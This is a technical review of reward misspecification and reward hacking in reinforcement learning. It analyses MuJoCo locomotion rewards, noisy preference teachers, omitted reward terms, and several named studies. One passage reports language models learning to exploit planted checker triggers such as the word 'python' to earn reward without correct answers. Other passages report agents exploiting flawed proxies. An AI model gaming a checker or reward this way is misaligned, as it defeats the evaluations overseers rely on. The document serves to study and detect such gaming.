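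Trackers can also lose sight of body parts, for example when one leg hides the other. If positions are measured relative to the torso and the program replaces missing readings with zeros, it places a lost foot at the torso. When the expert's foot is 1 m from the torso, the reward then falls to exp(−5) = 0.007, however good the robot's pose is. If 30% of readings disappear at random, the average reward is 0.7r + 0.002, which is almost the same as multiplying the original reward r by 0.7. But if the foot disappears whenever it swings behind the other leg, the agent has a reason to avoid that part of the stride.

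A low correlation between clean and corrupted rewards can't distinguish errors that change the average ranking of poses from random losses, which also lower the correlation but hardly change that ranking. Averaging many corrupted rewards for the same pose before comparing them with the clean reward would be better.

Replacing zeros with the last visible reading causes little error over short gaps, since a foot moving at 2 m/s covers only 1.6 cm in a Walker2d step, but over a long gap the reward would be based on an old pose. Leaving lost points out of E avoids false positions, but it raises the reward whenever a badly placed point disappears. If the robot can control which points the camera loses, it can earn reward by hiding badly placed ones.

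### Rewards learned from teachers who make mistakes

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher compares pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour, and a network r̂ learns a reward from the answers. Training fits r̂ to the labels under the assumption that the teacher prefers clip 1 with probability

exp(Σr̂ over clip 1) / (exp(Σr̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σr̂ over clip 2))

The agent then trains on r̂. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced the human with simulated teachers that compare clips by their true reward but make specific kinds of error:

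| Teacher | How it labels a pair of clips | Effect on r̂ with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stoc | Chooses at random, using the formula above with the true reward | None in principle, because r̂ assumes this kind of error |
| Mistake | Chooses the better clip, then flips 10% of labels | The better clip still wins 90% of comparisons |
| Myopic | Multiplies the reward k steps before the end of a clip by 0.9^k | r̂ favours clips that end well |
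| Equal | Calls clips equally good if their rewards are close | No wrong labels |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor | No wrong labels |

A myopic teacher makes systematic errors because it gives later steps more weight. In a 50-step clip, the first step has only 0.6% of the weight of the last, so a robot that stumbles early and recovers looks as good to the teacher as one that never stumbles.

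Lee and colleagues tested locomotion on Walker and Quadruped from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of MuJoCo tasks. Over ten runs, two algorithms, one based on SAC and one on PPO, learned fairly well from correct labels but often did poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers. Neither teacher prefers the worse clip on average, so the limited number of labels is the likely cause.

With 1,000 comparisons and a 10% error rate, about 100 labels are wrong. The label errors are independent, but once the reward model r̂ has fitted them, its error in a given posture is the same every time the agent visits that posture. The agent can therefore exploit this error as it could exploit a faulty sensor. Collecting more labels can remove the error, but running the simulator for longer doesn't.

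Which labels are wrong also matters. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) kept the share of wrong labels fixed and changed how the errors were distributed. It used *RIME* (2024), which filters out or flips labels that disagree strongly with r̂. The table shows true returns on the Control Suite's HalfCheetah task, averaged over five runs.

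| Which labels are wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Mostly pairs of similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs that r̂ scores most alike | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| A mix of the two criteria above | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

At error rates of 30% and 40%, the difference between random errors and errors on pairs that r̂ scores alike is more than four standard errors. A plausible reason is that random errors leave correct labels in the majority everywhere, even at 40%. The other scheme flips every label among the pairs where r̂ is least certain, so r̂ is trained only on wrong labels there. The filter helps little because it looks for labels that contradict a confident prediction.

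The pattern doesn't hold on every task. On Walker, errors on pairs that r̂ scored alike did less damage than random errors at 10%, 20% and 30%, though the differences were within the variation between runs. At 40%, errors between similar clips were much less harmful than random ones, with a return of 360 against 120. Li, Kethireddy and Das point out that similar clips usually have similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm.

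They also used a vision-language model as the teacher on CartPole. The smallest model got 46% of its comparisons wrong, and the agent scored −201, against −2,237 with random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's errors were in comparisons of similar images. But with a larger model that got 7% wrong, the agent scored −158, worse than the −22 with random errors. The larger models had one run each, so this reversal may be due to chance.

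### Errors the agent has to find first

An exploitable error does no harm if the agent never encounters it. Experiments in which an automatic checker rewards a language model for correct answers show this most clearly, because researchers can plant an error and know exactly what triggers it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

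In one cited study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, so tolerance of random errors also depends on the model being trained.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic tasks and planted errors in the checker that the model could learn to trigger. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage followed the product of how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model produced it before training.

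If a HalfCheetah reward includes a false bonus for one posture, and the untrained robot never takes that posture, PPO may never discover the bonus. The true return will then look as good as with a clean reward. A high true return could therefore mean either that the method resisted the error or that the robot never encountered it. Reporting how often the robot took that posture during training would show which happened.

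## Proxy rewards that leave out part of the objective

A proxy reward can do harm by leaving out part of the objective, much as a faulty sensor can by adding reward for the wrong behaviour. If an experimenter deletes the control cost from HalfCheetah's reward, the agent is still rewarded accurately for its forward speed on every step, but its reward no longer depends on how hard the motors work. This error isn't noise that averages out, so longer training makes the robot faster without giving it any reason to save effort.

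Most MuJoCo rewards are weighted sums of measured quantities such as speed and effort, so leaving out a term is the same as setting its weight to zero. The averaged-reward test then only compares how policies rank under the remaining terms and under the full sum, with no averaging.

### Omission and three related errors

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort wrong rewards into three types, using road traffic as an example:

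- Misweighting: the proxy has the right quantities in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for acceleration, which causes emissions.
- Wrong ontology: the proxy uses a different quantity for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- Wrong scope: the proxy covers only part of the domain, such as highways but not local streets, and so pushes congestion onto the local streets.

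Omitting a term is the extreme case of misweighting, in which the weight is zero. If HalfCheetah's weight on effort drops from 0.1 to 0.05, an extra unit of effort still has to add more than 0.05 m/s to raise the reward. At a weight of zero, any gain in speed raises the reward, however much effort it takes. Pan and colleagues have no separate type for omission, and they class a proxy that ignores political cost as a wrong ontology.

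The table translates each error into a MuJoCo reward.

| Error | Example | Behaviour the proxy can wrongly favour |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | HalfCheetah without the control cost | Full power for a slight gain in speed |
| Misweighting | Hopper with a survival bonus of 0.5 instead of 1 | Hopping fast and falling, over hopping slowly and staying up |
| Wrong ontology | Walker2d with foot speed in place of torso speed | Kicking on the spot, if the sensor ignores direction |
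| Wrong scope | HalfCheetah with speed measured only on the first 10 m | Stopping at the 10 m mark |

The earlier Hopper policy A, which hops at 2 m/s and falls after 400 steps, earns 1,200 points with the full survival bonus. A slower policy that hops at 0.4 m/s for 1,000 steps earns 1,400. Halving the bonus reverses the ranking, with A earning 1,000 points and the slower policy 900.

Replacing torso speed with foot speed in the reward is fairly safe if the sensor records direction. The speed terms then add up to a multiple of the foot's net forward distance, and a foot can't finish far ahead of the torso. On Walker2d, a lead of 0.5 m adds only 62.5 points. But if the sensor measures speed without direction, a robot can stand on one leg and swing the other foot 0.5 m forward and back twice a second. The foot then averages 2 m/s, and the robot earns about as much as if it were walking at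 that speed.

The scope error is much more damaging. A HalfCheetah running at 2 m/s and half power covers 10 m in 100 steps, earning 200 points for speed and losing 15 for effort. If it then switches off its motors, its total is 185 under either reward. If it runs for all 1,000 steps, it earns 1,850 under the true reward but only 50 under the proxy, which penalizes effort on the last 900 steps without rewarding speed.

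### What Pan and colleagues found

Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine proxy rewards and scored them on the true rewards. Their four environments were a traffic simulator, a model of COVID policy based on Austin, Texas, a simulator of blood glucose in diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. None was a MuJoCo locomotion task. In most comparisons, they varied the size of the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

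| Environment | Proxy | Type | Did the true reward drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontology | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | Misweighting | No |
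| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontology | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | Ontology | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces financial cost | Ontology | Yes |

Five proxies lowered the true reward. Four of them did so through what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, a sudden change in behaviour as the networks grow. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway never had to slow down, but it left the passengers in the stopped car stuck on the ramp.

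The two proxies that came closest to leaving out part of the objective both did harm. When the reward left out political cost, larger networks imposed COVID restrictions before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues judged it politically costly. The glucose proxy left out the price of treatment, and larger networks reduced the patient's risk by giving more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. It prevented fewer than that, so the treatment cost more overall.

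A bad proxy can look safe when the agent is too weak to exploit it. The small traffic networks earned good true rewards only because they hadn't learned the better way to raise average speed. Longer training can also expose the problem. On Riverraid, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell as training continued, even though the table lists no drop for that proxy with larger networks.

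Correlation between the proxy and true rewards gives little protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes per policy and found hacking even where it was strongly positive. The correlation was usually lower after training than before. This matters for methods such as the one in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which trains a policy against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. HalfCheetah's speed term alone would probably belong to such a set, because speed dominates the full reward.

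### Why an omission is rarely unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a policy on the proxy can never make it worse on the true reward. They call a true reward r and a proxy r′ hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π, r) < J(π′, r) and J(π, r′) > J(π′, r′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. This condition is weaker than requiring the proxy and the true reward to order all policies identically, because the proxy may assign equal value to two policies when the true reward does not.

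"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that earns 1 point for each room it cleans, out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

Even the milder omission is hackable if policies can be random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and never cleans another room, while a second always cleans only the kitchen. Under the proxy that omits the kitchen, the first policy gets 0.5 and the second gets 0, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1.

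Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In any task with finitely many states and actions, if the agent may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equal. This is because a policy's return is the sum, over states and actions, of each reward times the discounted number of times the policy collects it, so the two rewards correspond to two directions in the space of these visit counts. Unless the directions agree, some small change in the counts raises one return and lowers the other, and a slightly different random policy can make that change.

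The result also holds for sets limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, since these sets still allow small changes to a policy. It does not hold for finite sets of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to MuJoCo tasks because their states are continuous, but one pair of policies is enough to show that a proxy is hackable. If the proxy for HalfCheetah omits the control cost, a change of gait that adds 0.01 m/s of speed and 0.2 units of effort raises the proxy by 0.01 points per step but lowers the true reward by 0.01.

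That example also shows how strict the definition is, because a loss of 0.01 counts as much as a loss of 100. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring pairs whose true returns differ by less than some threshold. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the similar point that hackability alone doesn't show whether the resulting policy does well or badly.

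A proxy reward can also do harm without being hacked. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that policy-gradient training can stall near a poor behaviour if the proxy gives that behaviour more reward than the agent currently averages, even when the best behaviour still has the highest proxy reward. Removing the control cost from HalfCheetah's reward could have this effect. Thrashing on the spot at full power would then earn 0 points a step instead of −0.6, so the agent would have less reason to stop doing it.

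### The control cost, robot by robot

Suppose a HalfCheetah can run at 2 m/s with its six motors at half power, or at 2.3 m/s at full power. The control cost is 0.15 points a step at half power and 0.6 at full power.

| Policy | Proxy return, without control cost | Omitted control cost | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half power, 2 m/s | 2,000 | 150 | 1,850 |
| Full power, 2.3 m/s | 2,300 | 600 | 1,700 |

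Full power scores higher under the proxy but loses 150 points, or 8%, of the true return. Going from half to full power increases the penalty in the true reward by 0.45 points a step, so half power scores higher under the true reward whenever the extra power adds less than 0.45 m/s. If it adds more, full power scores higher under both rewards.

An agent that maximizes the proxy on HalfCheetah can lose at most 600 points an episode, because the omitted penalty is always between 0 and 0.6 a step. The same calculation for other robots uses the default settings on the Farama Foundation's task pages, such as *Ant* and *Humanoid*.

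| Robot | Cost per step at half power | Cost per step at full power | Most an episode can lose | Speed gain at which full power pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.00075 | 0.003 | 3 | 0.002 m/s |
| Walker2d | 0.0015 | 0.006 | 6 | 0.0045 m/s |
| Humanoid | 0.068 | 0.272 | 272 | 0.16 m/s |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.6 | 600 | 0.45 m/s |
| Ant | 1 | 4 | 4,000 | 3 m/s |

The limits on Hopper and Walker2d hold for any two policies, even if their episodes differ in length. On Hopper, removing the control cost can reverse the ranking of two policies only if their proxy returns differ by less than 3 points, so it is technically misspecification but has almost no practical effect.

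Ant is a much better test. At each step, an Ant that walks at 1 m/s and half power earns a survival bonus of 1 and a speed reward of 1, and loses 1 to the control cost, for a total of 1,000 points over a 1,000-step episode. If full power doubled its speed, its true return would drop to −1,000, while its return without the control cost would rise from 2,000 to 3,000.

Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions about the task, a proxy covering only some of the relevant features can lead to arbitrarily low true reward. On the MuJoCo robots, by contrast, the motors' limits restrict the damage from leaving out the control cost.

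### Experiments with a missing term

MuJoCo experiments that directly test leaving out part of the objective are harder to find than tests with noise, but some experiments come close. In the random-search experiment described earlier, removing Hopper's survival bonus helped because the robot no longer ended up standing still.

Romoff and colleagues left out part of the objective unintentionally. Their state-only reward estimator couldn't penalize effort, and its Reacher agent scored −99.9. At the study's control-cost weight of 1, running both motors at full power for 50 steps would subtract 100 points, so the agent seems to have used close to full power throughout. On HalfCheetah, the same estimator lowered the score by 1,218 points, about twice the largest drop that a missing control cost can explain if the motor commands stay within their limits. The estimator must also have lost information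 about speed, perhaps because the state before an action doesn't show how far that action will move the robot.

Opryshko and colleagues added false rewards to Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah rather than removing reward terms, but their set-up would also work for omissions. Besides the oracle agent, they ran a frozen policy, which starts from the same pretrained networks but stops learning. If further training on the proxy pushes the true return below that of the frozen policy, the training caused the drop.

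MO-Gymnasium, a library of tasks with several objectives, already allows a direct test because it splits the reward into its terms. According to the Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* page, weights of 1 for speed and 0.1 for control cost restore the usual reward, so an experimenter can train with weights of 1 and 0 and score with 1 and 0.1. The Hopper version adds a reward for jumping high, which has zero weight in the usual task, according to the foundation's *mo hopper* page. An experimenter could include height in the true reward and train on the usual task, which would leave out more of the objective than dropping the small control cost does.

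Leaving out the control cost is also normal early in a project. In its version 5 announcement, the Farama Foundation recommends setting the control cost weight to 0 when prototyping a new robot and raising it as needed. Its examples use weights of 0.001 and 0.05 for two four-legged robots, far below Ant's default of 0.5. A developer who never raises the weight from 0 is training on a proxy reward that omits the control cost.

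### Omissions by accident

Changes in software version have also removed reward terms without the experimenter's knowledge. Ant and Humanoid are penalized for strong contact forces, such as hard impacts. A user's bug report on GitHub, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, noted that these forces were always zero under MuJoCo 2.0, so both tasks lacked a penalty they had under older releases. The tasks' version numbers did not show the difference.

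| Robot and version | Contact cost |
|---|---|
| Ant, version 3 and earlier | Present, but reportedly always 0 with newer releases of the link to MuJoCo |
| Ant, version 4 | Off unless the user turns on contact forces |
| Ant, version 5 | Always included by default |
| Humanoid, version 3 and earlier | Present, but with the same reported fault as Ant |
| Humanoid, version 4 | Always 0 because of a bug |
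| Humanoid, version 5 | Restored |

The missing contact cost is small on Ant. Version 5 clips each of 78 force readings to between −1 and 1, squares them, adds them up and multiplies by 0.0005, so the cost is at most 0.039 points a step, or 39 an episode. That is about 1% of the maximum control cost. The contact cost could matter more on Humanoid, where the documentation lists a cap of 10. If the cap applies after weighting, the cost can reach 10 points a step, twice the survival bonus.

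Another error gave robots the survival bonus even on a step that left them in an unhealthy state. It affected Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid before version 5. Since a fall normally ends the episode, the error adds only one extra bonus per fall, which is 5 points on Humanoid and 1 on the others. That is trivial for a trained robot but not for a beginner that falls after 20 steps. The Farama Foundation says the correction led to faster learning.

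Someone who trains a policy in version 4 of Ant and scores it in version 5 is therefore training on a slightly misspecified reward, perhaps without realizing it. Reporting the versions of both the task and the physics software would let readers check for this mismatch.

### Uncertainty-aware reward discounting in a grid world

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes trusting a reward less when estimates of it disagree. The method, UARD, trains five estimators of each action's value and also uses reward estimates from three simulated human annotators. It picks actions by the score

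μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the estimators' mean value, σ_m is their disagreement (as a standard deviation), and σ_h is the annotators' disagreement. The main settings are λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5. An action with a value of 4, σ_m = 0.2 and σ_h = 1 gets a score of 4 / 2.2 = 1.82, so a certain action worth 2 would beat it.

When values are negative, the formula makes uncertainty raise the score instead of lowering it. An uncertain action worth −4 scores −1.82 and ranks above a certain action worth −2. Singha's proofs that uncertainty lowers the score assume a positive value. On Reacher, where every reward is negative, the method would favour uncertain actions.

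The grid-world test has a planted trap and a hidden true reward. The goal gives 10 points, each step costs 0.1, and the trap has an observed reward of 4 but a true penalty. On a 6-by-6 grid, with ten runs of 500 episodes, Singha reports:

| Agent | Observed return | True return | Trap visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 57.8 | −19.8 | 16.2 |
| Five estimators, no discounting | 42.1 | −27.7 | 14.5 |
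| UARD | 9.1 | −4.0 | 0 |

This is a real test of misspecification, and ordinary Q-learning clearly hacks the reward. UARD avoids this, but the figures don't show that it learned the task. Episodes last at most 40 steps, and an agent that wanders for the whole episode without reaching the goal gets UARD's true return of −4.0. UARD's observed return of 9.1 fits an agent that walks almost straight to the goal. The same behaviour could not easily produce both returns. The gap between observed and true return is 13.1, but Singha reports 3.2, which raises the reduction in that gap from 83% to 95.9%.

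Results on a 10-by-10 grid with three traps raise the same doubt. Over the last 100 episodes, UARD made 274 trap visits, 93.6% fewer than DQN's 4,290. Its average observed return was 1.23. If it had reached the goal in every episode, it would have averaged at least 2 points after step costs, plus about 11 from the traps, so it must usually have missed the goal. Singha attributes the low return to successfully avoiding the traps, but that doesn't explain why the agent missed the 10 points at the goal. A separate comparison gives only 10 trap visits for the same method on a grid of the same size.

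The simulated annotators also make the trap easier to detect, because the simulation makes them disagree more there. According to the appendix, each annotator reports the true reward plus Gaussian noise. Two have constant noise levels of 0.1 and 0.3, and the third has a noise level of 1 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere. Their typical disagreement is therefore about 0.6 at a trap and 0.2 on other tiles. The main text describes the annotators differently, with one partly deceived by the traps.

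Without the annotators, discounting by the estimators' disagreement still cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4. This result is better evidence for the method because it doesn't rely on annotators whose noise depends on where the traps are. Using only the annotators left 9 visits.

UARD would have more trouble with an omitted term than with a trap, because it assumes that large reward errors come with high uncertainty. If every annotator forgets the control cost, the annotators agree, and the value estimates converge as training on the same proxy continues. On HalfCheetah at full power, the error would be 0.6 points per step, with almost no disagreement to reveal it. Singha acknowledges that the method preserves biases the annotators share.

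### Is a Walker2d return of 350 a sign of hacking?

Singha also tested UARD against PPO and SAC on Hopper and Walker2d, but without a planted trap. On Walker2d, Singha treats a return of about 110 as aligned behaviour and the baselines' returns of about 350 as exploitation of the simulator through vibrating joints or unnatural postures. On Hopper, Singha treats a return of 42 as aligned.

These thresholds are based mainly on reference policies trained with a joint-acceleration penalty weighted by 0.1. Over 20 seeds, the policies averaged 108.3 on Walker2d and 41.1 on Hopper. Singha trained them separately from UARD to avoid circular reasoning, and reports visually checking policies above the thresholds for stable movement. The paper also credits the Walker2d threshold to a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, but these MuJoCo tasks first appeared in Gym in 2016, so the survey can't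 have set a threshold for their returns.

The idea behind the test is sound. If the true objective includes smooth movement, the usual Walker2d reward is a proxy that omits a term, and an agent could gain speed by shaking its joints. To show this, the experiment would have to score every agent with the acceleration penalty included, because a high return on the usual reward doesn't show whether the agent moved smoothly.

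A return of 350 is also very low for Walker2d. PPO passed 2,200 with clean rewards in the studies described earlier, and a robot that stands still for the full 1,000 steps earns about 1,000. If 110 is the ordinary return, a robot moving forward must have fallen within 110 steps, or 0.88 seconds. On Hopper, for which the Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800, a return of 42 would mean falling within about a third of a second, so neither return suggests stable locomotion.

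The 108.3 may instead be the return after subtracting the acceleration penalty, which Singha doesn't specify. A robot could then earn 2,000 points from the task and lose most of them to the penalty. That would explain the low figure but make the comparison unfair, because the reference policy's score would include a penalty that the baselines' scores don't.

The UARD agent's stable return of about 110 could mean that it moves smoothly, or that it never learned to walk. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), on training humanoid robots, argues that an evaluation statistic is also a proxy, and that the test set-up can bias it even if no agent optimizes that statistic. The threshold of 110 is a good example, because under it a robot that falls early ranks above one that walks well.

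Singha then added Gaussian noise to the annotations. As the noise rose from 0% to 30%, the baselines' average number of safety violations rose from 6.2 to 23.4, while UARD's rose only from 0.3 to 0.4. Because the noise has a mean of zero, this tests noise tolerance more than misspecification. Singha also describes the baselines as training on the observed reward. If they didn't use the annotations, something other than the noise must have caused their violations to rise.

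The paper lists several of its limitations. All the annotators are simulated, and real people get tired, change their minds and have biases that Gaussian noise doesn't capture. The penalty settings are fixed, although a strong penalty can prevent useful exploration early in training and a weak one can fail to stop exploitation later. Training also takes two to three times as much computation as with a single estimator.

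### What a sound test reports

A test of an omitted term should plot the observed return, the true return and the omitted term over training. Gymnasium's version 5 environments make this easy by reporting each reward term separately. However, they multiply the reported control cost by its weight, so a weight of zero makes the logged cost zero, however large the actions are. It is safer to keep the normal weight and use a wrapper that adds the control cost back to the training reward, which cancels the penalty. The control-cost entry in logs from older versions is also unreliable, because it sometimes contained the contact cost.

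The test also needs a policy trained on the full reward with the same algorithm, number of steps and seeds. Scoring both policies on both rewards separates the possible explanations:

| Proxy-trained policy compared with the full-reward policy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Higher observed return, lower true return | The agent exploited the omission |
| Lower on both | The agent failed to learn |
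| About equal on both | The omission made little difference at this level of training |
| Higher on both | The proxy was easier to learn from |

The first row meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy, since the two trained policies are the pair that the definition requires. The result in the third row should be followed by another run with larger networks or longer training, because in Pan and colleagues' experiments some proxies did harm only once the agent was strong enough.

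The same comparison would settle the question about Walker2d. Suppose the reference policy earns 110 points from the task and loses 10 to the acceleration penalty, for a true return of 100. A PPO agent that earns 350 and loses 300 would have a true return of 50 and would be exploiting the missing penalty. If it lost only 50, its true return would be 300, and it would beat the reference policy on both task reward and true return.
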